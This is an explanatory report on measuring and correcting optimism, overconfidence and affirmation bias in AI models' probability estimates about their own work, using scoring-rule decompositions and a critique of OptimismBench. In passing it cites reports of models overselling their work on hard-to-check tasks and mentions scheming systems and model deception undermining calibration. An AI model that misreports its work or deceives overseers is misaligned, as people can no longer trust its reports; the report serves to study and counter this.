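# Using calibration on checkable questions to detect optimism in AI models' claims about themselves

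## What the method is meant to do

AI models now routinely judge whether their own work is sound, how reliable they are at some task, and whether an action they propose is safe. People can check few of these judgements before they have to act on them. One proposed remedy is to ask the same model many questions with known answers, measure how far its probabilities run too high or too low, and adjust its claims about itself by that amount.

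Suppose a software engineer asks an AI coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code) to fix a bug in a login service. The agent writes a patch and gives it a 90% chance of being correct. No automated test covers the bug, the engineer has no time to read the code, and nobody will ever test the fix. The engineer has only the agent's estimate to go on, and its usefulness depends on how often patches the agent rates at 90% are correct.

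Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) begin *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with a similar case. An agent estimates a 72% chance that its patch will work before writing any code and 92% after finishing it, and the patch then fails. One failure proves little, since 8 in 100 such patches should fail even if the 92% estimate is accurate. But the researchers note that such self-assessment is the default when nothing else verifies the work. If the estimates were reliable, a company could accept highly rated patches automatically and send doubtful ones to human reviewers, but unreliable estimates would let bad code through.

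The method has three steps:

1. Collect a few hundred checkable questions, that is, questions whose answers somebody knows or will know, and record the model's probability for each. The mean stated probability minus the observed rate is the model's signed bias.
2. Assume that the same bias is present in the model's unverifiable self-assessments, the claims about its own work, reliability or safety that nobody can check in time, at acceptable cost, or at all.
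3. Correct those self-assessments for the bias.

Suppose the engineer's company has 200 old patches from the same agent, all with good tests. The agent's mean estimate for them was 85%, and 130 of them, or 65%, passed. The signed bias is +20 percentage points, and the crudest correction turns the 90% for the new patch into 70%. (Plain subtraction would also turn 10% into minus 10%, so a serious version needs a better rule.)

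Others have published similar ideas. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) considers forecasts more than a year ahead, for which there will be no known answers to train on. It proposes using forecasts over one to twelve months as a "lab" to learn which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate predictions. People should be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy work well, because an opaque trick that happens to score well gives no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is closer to the method described here. It proposes testing how well an AI's habits of reasoning perform in many settings that resemble the real one, "and then hope this performance measurement transfers", but acknowledges that sufficiently similar settings may be hard to build.

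### Four reasons a claim cannot be checked

Measuring signed bias requires an observed rate, and some uncheckable claims have none even in principle. Probabilities given for claims about the future, or for claims that are too expensive to check, could still be scored. Claims about what would have happened can be scored only if somebody can rerun the case, and claims with no agreed standard of truth cannot be scored.

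A model that assigns a 95% probability to a database design still coping with the traffic in three years has made an ordinary forecast, which anyone can score when the three years are up. That is too late to help whoever must choose the design now, but such forecasts eventually show whether the correction was right.

The obstacle to checking the engineer's patch is cost, because a week of expert review would settle the matter. The company can therefore avoid the transfer assumption by paying for the review of a random sample of patches and measuring the bias on exactly the kind of claim it cares about. Sometimes the obstacle is danger instead. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses an "overall safety assessment", which is an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically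 pursue a hidden objective. Whether the system is scheming is a matter of fact, but developers cannot check a sample of such cases, because they cannot safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does.

Some claims are about what would have happened otherwise, such as "without my extra check, the update would have deleted the customer records". The check was in place, so nobody saw what the update would have done without it. An engineer may be able to restore a saved copy of the system and run the update without the check. If there are many similar cases, a randomised trial can show how often records are deleted when the precaution is absent. That is enough to find the signed bias of the whole group of claims, but not to score any single one. Neither method is possible for a claim about a one-off decision in a company or a government.

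The hardest claims to deal with are those for which people have no agreed standard of truth. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* contrasts forecasting, where accuracy is fairly straightforward to establish, with conceptual clarification, where it is hard to say what makes a clarification good. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear evaluation criteria fuzzy. Fuzzy tasks are a problem mainly when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. People can reliably judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down the criteria. One can always ask a model instead for the probability that most of five named experts will call an argument sound. That probability can be scored, but it is about the experts' verdict rather than the argument itself. If the experts share a mistake, a model with perfect calibration on their verdicts will be wrong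 about the argument.

Many of the most important claims fall into several of these categories at once. For example, "the next model is safe" is dangerous to check, is partly about the future, and depends on what its author means by "safe."

### Calibration, overconfidence, optimism and affirmation

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, averages the size of the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy but ignores its direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) points out that a model with an error of 5 on this measure could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither.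 Correcting a claim requires knowing which way to adjust it, so the method uses the signed bias, which keeps the direction of the gap.

Overconfidence is overestimating how often one will be right or succeed. A model that expects to get 80 of 100 trivia questions right but gets 60 is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Optimism bias means giving desirable outcomes too much probability and undesirable ones too little. A model shows this bias if it gives new restaurants a 70% chance of surviving their first three years when half of them do, and a 5% chance of a serious kitchen fire when the true figure is 10%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for the bias differently. It has a model estimate how likely a good or bad situation is for an abstract person and then for the model itself, and counts a more favorable answer for itself as optimism. This comparison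 needs no known answers, but it cannot distinguish a bias from a true difference. For example, it would count a language model as optimistic for correctly saying that it is less likely than a person to catch influenza.

Affirmation bias is giving too much probability to whatever outcome the question names, good or bad. Suppose a model gives a start-up a 65% chance of succeeding and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance of failing. The two add up to 120%, so at least one is too high. Optimism cannot explain why the model puts the chance of failure at 55% rather than the 35% implied by its first answer. Cho and Koshiyama call the pattern compound overclaim when a model's average answer to each form of the question exceeds 50%. But the score they report as optimism is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that answered 80% and 20% would score zero, however unrealistic the 80% was,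 so a high score is better evidence of affirmation bias than of optimism.

When an agent is asked about its own success, overconfidence and optimism bias both raise its estimate, because a correct patch is both what the agent needs to succeed and what everyone hopes for. The question is usually worded around that outcome too, so affirmation bias can raise the estimate further. The +20 points on the company's old patches could come from any of the three biases.

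Neutral questions help distinguish overconfidence from optimism. Few people care whether a given town's hottest day last year fell in July or August, so a model that answers 100 such questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right is overconfident but not optimistic. A model can also be overconfident and pessimistic, as when it gives a 95% chance of failure to projects of which 80% fail.

The differences between the three errors matter for the second step of the method, because each error would carry over to different kinds of questions. Optimism bias should also appear in forecasts about other people's projects. Affirmation bias should depend on the wording, so the same agent would overestimate the probability of a fault if the engineer asked how likely the patch is to contain one. Overconfidence about one's own work need not appear in either case. A company that measures one of these errors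 and subtracts it from a claim affected by another may well make the claim less accurate.

### The early evidence

Much of the hope that models can assess themselves goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The paper began with multiple-choice questions. When models only had to pick a lettered option, the largest models' probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers well, and the match generally improved with model size. The format mattered a good deal, however, and replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration.

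Next they had models write their own answers to tasks such as trivia questions, arithmetic problems and programming. They showed each answer back to the model and recorded the probability it gave that the answer was true. Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, they became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But the examples came from the same task and showed which answers were right, and that information isn't available for self-assessments that can't be verified.

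In a further experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's forecasts still separated the arithmetic problems it got right from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Calibration transferred much less well, and the probabilities on new tasks were mostly too low. On a task of completing the last word of a story passage, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Training on three more kinds of task improved calibration on a set of mathematical word problems left out of the training, but changed the error there from underconfidence to overconfidence, so the direction of the bias depended on which questions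 the training had covered.

A quick test in the same work suggests the opposite. A model with further training on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment, which pulled extreme probabilities towards the middle at the same strength throughout, largely fixed this on three evaluations. That is roughly what the method needs, although all three evaluations had known answers. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that they had used only five datasets of open-ended tasks, and that intentional deception by a model would disrupt the trends they found.

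Later work on agents is less favourable. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' predicted success rates are far higher than their actual ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models overselling their work, mostly on tasks that are difficult or hard to check.

### The transfer assumption

Let C be a model's signed bias on checkable questions and U its signed bias on claims that nobody can check. Subtracting C from those claims leaves an average error of U − C. If C is +20 points and U is +15, the corrected claims are on average 5 points too low instead of 15 too high. If U is only +5, they end up 15 points too low, and the engineer would have done better to leave them uncorrected. In general, the correction reduces the average error only if C has the same sign as U and is less than twice its size.

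Nobody can observe U. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a model on a substitute because they cannot evaluate performance on the true task, they cannot directly measure whether success on the substitute carries over. The evidence has to come from stand-ins, in which researchers measure bias on one kind of checkable question, use it to predict the bias on another kind, and then check the prediction against the answers. The method works only if the transfer assumption is true, which is an empirical question. The assumption is that a model's signed bias on questions people can check is close enough to its signed bias on claims they cannot check for the correction to do more good than harm.

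## Separating bias from the other parts of forecast error

A model's predicted probabilities of success can be poor because they are too high on average, or because they don't distinguish the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Correcting for signed bias addresses only the first problem. Weather forecasters worked out how to divide forecast error into parts long before anyone applied the method to language models.

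Suppose a coding agent has written 100 patches, all with good tests, and has estimated the probability that each will pass. It gave 50 patches a probability of 0.9, and 30 of them passed. It gave the other 50 a probability of 0.6, and 20 passed. The mean forecast is 0.75 and half the patches passed, so the signed bias is +0.25.

### The Brier score and Murphy's three terms

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, squares the gap between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A patch rated 0.9 scores 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails, while a patch rated 0.6 scores 0.16 or 0.36. The agent's 100 forecasts have an average score of 0.305. The company would have scored better, at 0.25, by ignoring the agent's estimates and assuming 0.5 for every patch.

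Someone who believes the probability is p but states q can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q = p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. By the same algebra, if a forecaster gives every event in a group the probability f and a share o of them happen, the group's mean score is o(1 − o) + (f − o)². For the patches rated 0.9 that is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and for those rated 0.6 it is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. The two groups are the same size, so the overall score is the average of the two, 0.305.

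In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published the split that most people now use. With r for the share of all the events that happen, and each average taken over all the forecasts, it is:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (f − o)², the squared gap between what the forecaster stated and what happened. Despite the name, lower is better. The gaps here are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 0.065.
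- Resolution is the average of (o − r)². It is high when the forecaster's groups turn out very differently from one another. The agent's groups passed at rates of 60% and 40%, against 50% overall, so resolution is only 0.01.
- Uncertainty is r(1 − r), the variance of the outcomes. It is largest when half the events happen, as here, where it is 0.25.

The total is 0.065 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.305. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains reliability and resolution more intuitively, as differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts. The agent's own forecasts score 0.305. Forecasting each group's actual pass rate, 0.6 or 0.4, would score 0.24, and forecasting the overall rate of 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Reliability is the difference between the first two scores, the 0.065 that the agent loses by using the wrong numbers. Resolution is the difference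 between the last two, the 0.01 that the agent's sorting of the patches would gain if the numbers were right.

Uncertainty matters when comparing forecasters who faced different cases. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of two hypothetical diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first looks better, but only 10% of that doctor's patients had the disease, so forecasting 10% for every patient would have scored 0.09. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% had the disease, and forecasting 45% for every patient would have scored about 0.25, slightly worse than the doctor did.

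When an agent predicts its own success, its competence affects the outcomes it is predicting. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks and states 95% every time has a Brier score of 0.0475, even if it cannot tell which tasks it will fail. An agent's Brier score can therefore improve just because the agent has become better at coding.

Yates also shows that a badly calibrated forecaster can have better resolution than a perfectly calibrated one. When market analyst A gives a share a 20% chance of rising, it rises 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, it rises 70% of the time. When analyst B says 20%, the share always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. A is perfectly calibrated and B is badly miscalibrated, but an investor should hire B and bet against B's forecasts. Yates complained that researchers were preoccupied with calibration and neglected resolution, which he considered the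 more fundamental skill.

### Where the signed bias appears

Murphy's reliability term does not show the direction of an error. It equals the square of the signed bias plus the variance of the gaps between groups, or 0.0625 + 0.0025 in the example. Yates's covariance decomposition gives the signed bias a term of its own:

Brier score = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts + (signed bias)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

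For the 100 patches this is 0.25 + 0.0225 + 0.0625 − 0.03 = 0.305. The covariance measures whether higher forecasts go to the patches that pass, and Yates considered it central to forecasting skill. The agent's forecasts averaged 0.78 for the patches that passed and 0.72 for those that failed. Multiplying the difference of only 0.06 by the outcome variance of 0.25 gives a covariance of 0.015.

The formula is awkward because it penalizes variance in the forecasts, even though forecasts that never vary can't covary with outcomes. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, regroups the terms into three that can never be negative: the squared difference between the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes (0.1225 here), a measure of the shortfall from perfect correlation (0.12), and the squared bias (0.0625). Bias accounts for about a fifth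 of this agent's Brier score.

Bias can be a small part of forecast error. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with prediction markets. Squared bias accounted for 2–9% of the models' mean squared error. The rest was variance, some of which no forecaster could remove, because outcomes are partly unpredictable.

A forecaster can be less biased than another and still score worse, as happened in Yates's own data. He asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games, and scored the probability each gave to the home team winning. Home teams won 65% of the games, and the forecasts of their chances were about 14 percentage points too low on average. The forecaster with the best Brier score, 0.176, had a signed bias of −0.16. The forecaster with the worst score, 0.369, had a smaller bias of −0.12, but gave home teams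 slightly lower chances in the games they won than in those they lost. Squared bias accounted for only 0.014 of that person's score.

The sign of the bias depends on which event counts as 1. If Yates had scored the visiting team's chances, the same forecasts would have had a positive bias of the same size. If half the questions ask whether a patch will pass and half ask whether it will fail, an agent that always favors success can have a signed bias near zero. Measuring optimism therefore requires recording every forecast as the probability of the desirable outcome, although the original wording still matters for detecting affirmation bias.

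The expected calibration error loses the sign at an earlier step, because it takes the absolute gap in each bin of forecasts before averaging. For the 100 patches the result is 0.25. Two hypothetical agents whose patches also fall into groups with pass rates of 60% and 40% could have the same error. One states 0.35 and 0.15, which is 0.25 too low for both groups. The other states 0.85 and 0.15, which is 0.25 too high for the first group and 0.25 too low for the second. Their signed biases are −0.25 and zero, so subtracting 0.25 from their forecasts would make both worse.

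The signed bias of a set of forecasts can never be larger in size than their calibration error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.11 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on questions about news events. The model's signed bias on those questions was therefore between −0.11 and +0.11, but the calibration error alone does not show where in that range it fell.

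### What removing the bias leaves behind

Subtracting 0.25 from each of the original agent's forecasts turns 0.9 into 0.65 and 0.6 into 0.35, which brings the signed bias to zero. Reliability falls from 0.065 to 0.0025. The Brier score falls from 0.305 to 0.2425, slightly better than answering 0.5 every time. Resolution stays at 0.01 because the same patches are still grouped together, and the AUROC stays at 0.6.

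Removing bias improves some decisions because it helps a company judge how much to trust a batch of work, but it doesn't help separate the good work in the batch from the bad. If the company merges any patch rated above 0.8 without review, it merges 50 patches using the uncorrected estimates, and 20 of them are faulty. Using the corrected estimates, it merges none automatically. But 30 of those 50 patches were good, and the corrected estimates don't help the company find them, since all 50 are now rated 0.65. If the company can review only half of its patches, the correction makes no difference, because it would review the same 50 as before.

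The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert say that statistical correction can, at least in principle, always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution requires new information, for instance from running another test or having a second model read the code.

Even the repair to reliability depends on having enough data. With 100 outcomes, the standard error of the signed bias is about 0.05, so the agent's true bias could plausibly be anywhere from +0.15 to +0.35. Sampling error also inflates the terms of Murphy's split. A perfectly calibrated agent with two groups of 50 patches, passing at true rates of 60% and 40%, would still show a reliability of about 0.005 on average, because observed rates rarely match true ones. The 0.0025 left after the subtraction is therefore no evidence of remaining miscalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability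 forecasts* warns that the split computed from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Using more groups increases this overstatement, since each group has fewer outcomes.

### Recalibration with an intercept and a slope

Besides sometimes giving impossible probabilities, plain subtraction moves every forecast by the same amount even if only the extreme ones are wrong. The usual remedy is to work with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. It has no upper or lower limit, so any shift still converts back into a valid probability. The recalibrated probability q comes from

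log-odds(q) = a + b × log-odds(p)

where a is the intercept and b is the slope. A statistician chooses the two numbers that best fit earlier forecasts and their outcomes. This is Platt scaling, named after John Platt, who developed it to turn the raw scores of classification programs into probabilities.

The intercept multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, so a negative intercept lowers them all. The slope corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too timid. A slope below 1 pulls them towards 0.5, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed one model's calibration by changing only the slope, with no intercept.

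For the 100 patches, the best fit is an intercept of about −0.59 and a slope of about 0.45. These turn 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.4, which are exactly the observed rates. The fit is exact only because it has two parameters and two groups to match. Shifting the log-odds by −1.3 without changing the slope also removes the signed bias, but it gives 0.71 and 0.29, which are too far apart, and the Brier score is slightly worse than for a constant 0.5.

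| Forecasts for the two groups | Signed bias | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | +0.25 | 0.065 | 0.01 | 0.305 |
| 0.65 and 0.35, after subtracting 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.2425 |
| 0.71 and 0.29, intercept only | 0 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.252 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, intercept and slope | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 for every patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

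As long as the slope is positive, the formula keeps forecasts in the same order, so it has the same limitation as subtraction. It also adjusts probabilities the agent never stated. For example, it would raise a forecast of 0.1 to 0.17, but no data supports that change because the agent's lowest forecast was 0.6.

Separating intercept from slope matters when a correction is transferred to other questions, because a slope error can look like optimism. Consider a model whose only fault is that its forecasts are too extreme, so that correcting them takes a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of zero. Events it rates at 0.9 happen about 73% of the time, and events it rates at 0.1 happen about 27% of the time. Its signed bias is +0.17 on easy tasks, where it mostly states 0.9, and −0.17 on hard tasks, where it mostly states 0.1. Subtracting the bias measured on easy tasks from forecasts on hard ones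 would double the error, but the same slope would correct both. Researchers have recalibrated coding agents' estimates of their own success in this general way. The formula is also the natural candidate for claims that nobody can check, provided its slope and intercept carry over.

### Bias, information and noise

Poor resolution can have two causes. An agent may lack evidence about whether its patch works, or it may have the evidence but respond to it erratically, stating a probability of 0.9 for one patch and 0.6 for a nearly identical one. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model called BIN to distinguish the two causes.

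They illustrate bias, information and noise with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. Without seeing either toss, the forecaster should say 0.25. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. This variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0 or 0.6. These forecasts average 0.3 rather than 0.25, and the excess is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the toss of an unrelated fair coin for the first toss will say 0 or 0.5, which gives the correct average, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

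In the full model, a hidden quantity sums up everything relevant to the event, and the event happens if that quantity is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it. Bias is the mean of the reading minus the mean of the hidden quantity, information is the covariance between the two, and noise is the variance of the reading minus that covariance. The model assumes that the hidden quantity and the reading follow normal distributions, and that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

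BIN has several advantages over the splits of Murphy and Yates. It estimates bias and noise on an unbounded scale. On the probability scale, a forecaster whose average forecast is near 1 has little room to vary, so large bias forces noise to be small. BIN can also break down scores other than Brier's, and it gives the probability that one group of forecasters has less bias or noise than another. However, it relies on several assumptions, including that the questions are independent of one another and that forecasters within a group are interchangeable.

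Satopää and colleagues applied BIN to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and looked at forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. Ordinary forecasters overestimated the probability of change. "Superforecasters", the top 2% from each year, had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals. Lower noise accounted for an improvement equal to 23.5% of the untrained group's score, lower bias for 15% and better information for 8.1%. Training in probabilistic reasoning, which was designed to correct biases, helped individuals almost entirely by reducing noise.

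Satopää and colleagues use different terms from this report. They use "overconfidence" for forecasts that lie too far from the base rate, and treat it as an effect of noise. They would call an agent that expects to succeed too often biased. Roughly, their bias corresponds to the intercept in the recalibration formula, and excess noise calls for a slope below 1.

Combining several forecasts is an easier way to reduce noise than recalibrating them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. With an AI model, one can ask the same question several times and combine the answers. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers from GPT-OSS-120B instead of using one, its Brier score improved from 0.187 to 0.179, while its calibration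 error barely moved, from 0.110 to 0.107. Repetition also works for claims that nobody can check, because differences between answers to an identical question are noise whatever the truth is, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Turtel and colleagues, who include two of BIN's creators, also used BIN to study what training changes in an AI forecaster. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five scoring rules as rewards, and tested the results on 965 other questions. Training with the Brier score and training with a logarithmic score both lowered the Brier score on the test from 0.186 to about 0.165, but in the BIN analysis, the gains came from different sources. Better information produced an improvement equal to 3.7% of the original model's score under the Brier reward but only 1.3% under the logarithmic reward, which reduced noise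 more. The contrast persisted when they repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds, although they tested only one base model.

Unlike in the human tournament, lower bias made the largest contribution under all five rewards in the main analysis, between 3.7% and 6.6%. BIN estimates a signed bias, but the researchers compared only its size, so these percentages do not show its direction. The trained models stated low probabilities much more often than the original model did, which suggests that the original expected too many events to happen. The answer was "yes" for 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, so part of what the models learned may have been to state lower probabilities for questions of this kind. That habit would help on future news questions, but could make a model too pessimistic about coding tasks it usually completes.

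## Measuring optimism on questions that can be checked

The engineer's company can score its agent on old patches, but those scores don't show whether a high estimate comes from optimism. To find out, the company needs questions on many other subjects. It has to build this set with some care, because several other habits produce the same errors as optimism.

### Building the question set

People should label the desirable outcome of each question before they see any forecasts, and write down who it is desirable for, since a fall in the oil price is good news for drivers but bad news for Norway, which exports oil. The set should also include questions on which hardly anyone has a preference, because errors on those can't be optimism.

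Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change, and usually it doesn't. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that holds contests for AI programs, reported that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its contest for the second quarter of 2025 resolved "No". If the good outcomes in a question set are mostly changes, such as a ceasefire, a model that overestimates change in general will look optimistic. So about half of the good outcomes should be things staying as they are, such as a bank remaining solvent. The questions should also range from easy to hard, because a model's errors vary with difficulty.

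The company then asks each question twice, once for the probability of the good outcome and once for the probability of the bad one. It uses separate conversations so that the model can't adjust one answer to match the other. The two outcomes must be exact opposites, such as "profitable within a year" and "not profitable within a year". "Profitable" and "bankrupt" are not exact opposites, because many firms are neither.

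A model that already knows an answer makes almost no error on it, so leaked answers make bias look smaller than it is. The simplest protection is to use questions that resolve after the model's training data ends. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed after the latest of the models' training cutoffs. If a model can search the news, its search needs a cutoff too. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) dated each article by when a web crawler collected it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not adequately replace these cutoffs. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know the answers.

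An unbiased forecaster with a Brier score of about 0.20 has errors with a standard deviation of about 0.45. With 400 questions, the 95% margin on the mean error is then 1.96 × 0.45 / √400 = 0.044, or ±4.4 percentage points. Asking each question ten times barely narrows the margin, because most of the spread comes from the outcomes and each question has only one. Halving the margin takes 1,600 questions. Dividing the original 400 equally among four subjects gives a margin of ±8.8 points for each subject and ±12.5 for the difference between any two. A set large enough to detect optimism may therefore be far too small to show whether a model is as optimistic about medicine as about software. Questions about the same event also add less information than the same number of independent questions, which is one reason to limit them, as Nel did by taking at most two from any series.

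### How two framings separate two biases

Let p be how often the good outcome happens, g the model's mean probability for it, and b its mean probability for the bad outcome. The mean errors are:

e1 = g − p for the good outcome

e2 = b − (1 − p) for the bad outcome

Optimism raises g and lowers b, while affirmation bias raises both. If each bias is equally strong in both framings, e1 is affirmation bias plus optimism, and e2 is affirmation bias minus optimism. Solving for the two gives:

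optimism = (e1 − e2) / 2

affirmation bias = (e1 + e2) / 2

Suppose the good outcome happens 50% of the time, and the model gives it 70% and the bad outcome 40%. Then e1 is +20 points and e2 is −10, so optimism is 15 points and affirmation bias is 5.

Putting the definitions of e1 and e2 back into these formulas shows an important difference between the biases:

affirmation bias = (g + b − 1) / 2

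optimism = (g + 1 − b) / 2 − p

The true rate p cancels out of the first formula, so measuring affirmation bias doesn't require knowing the answers. In the second formula, (g + 1 − b) / 2 is the average of the two probabilities the model gave for the good outcome, g directly and 1 − b by implication. Optimism is the amount by which that average exceeds the true rate, so measuring it requires knowing the true rate, however the question is worded.

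The engineer can use the first formula on the untested patch. If the agent gives a 90% chance that the patch is correct and, in a fresh conversation, a 20% chance that it is faulty, the affirmation bias is 5 points and the corrected estimate is 85%. This estimate still includes any optimism, because the formula corrects only for affirmation bias.

The assumption of equal strength can be wrong. A model that inflates good outcomes by 20 points and judges bad ones accurately would be measured as 10 points optimistic and 10 points affirming. Neutral questions help detect this error, because a real affirmation bias of 10 points should appear on them too.

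### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models from eight companies paired questions of this kind. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on academic life, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes but feels unsure of some topics. The model estimates the probability that the student will pass the exam and, separately, the probability that the student will not. Each model answered every question five to ten times, and the researchers discarded answers of exactly 50%. Because the scenarios are invented, there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with.

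The researchers calculate each pair's Skew as P(good) − (100 − P(bad)) and describe positive scores as optimistic. Fourteen models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. On 15 control items that stated the true rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated the rate and scored zero.

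Skew simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which is twice the affirmation bias, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% scores +20, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 80%. The model in the paper's opening example, which rates a start-up's chance of success at 70% and of failure at 15%, scores −15, which counts as pessimism under the paper's own rule.

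The prompts in the appendix show that both questions ask for the probability of the outcome they name. The label "optimistic" would make more sense if the researchers had reversed the scale of the negative question. In the appendix's example, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, and Cho and Koshiyama score the pair at −8 and call it pessimistic. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing. Nobody knows how many such students pass, so we can't tell whether 72% or 80% is pessimistic.

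The data can still say something about relative optimism. All the models judged the same scenarios, so the unknown true rate is the same for all of them, and the average of the direct and implied probabilities ranks them by optimism. Cho and Koshiyama give the necessary figures for six models, from a pilot with five runs:

| Model | Mean P(good) | Mean P(bad) | Skew | Average of direct and implied P(good) |
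|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |

Sonnet, one of the two supposed pessimists, scores as slightly more optimistic than Haiku and Gemini Pro, which the paper counts as optimists. The differences in the last column are small and may be partly noise, because discarding answers of 50% removed different answers for different models. But the six models differ by only 5 points in optimism and by about 10 in affirmation bias.

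Skew is an informative and fairly stable measure of affirmation bias. Changing the sampling temperature moved it by less than a point, and addressing the scenario to "you" instead of "a person" moved it by less than two. Across 17 models and six languages, its standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 between languages for the same model. Adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario instead of a discouraging one changed the estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet, but neither model's Skew changed sign.

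Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their chat versions, which have had further training as assistants (post-training). Post-training lowered Skew in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9. Skew rose by 53.5 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 in the one Mistral pair. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, which is almost perfectly consistent, but Qwen3-1.7B moved further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4. Only about 60% of responses from the two largest Llama base models were usable, and only 11% from Mistral's. Still, the Qwen and Llama results are good evidence that post-training can shift affirmation bias in either direction.

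The self-debiasing test is harder to interpret. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and telling it to correct for this lowered its mean estimate from 49.5 to 46.0. The researchers conclude that a warning removes only about a third of the model's bias. But a model that corrected its optimism perfectly would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise those for bad ones by the same amount, leaving both the mean estimate and Skew unchanged. The lower mean shows that GPT-5.4 became less inclined to affirm whatever it was asked about, but not whether it became less optimistic.

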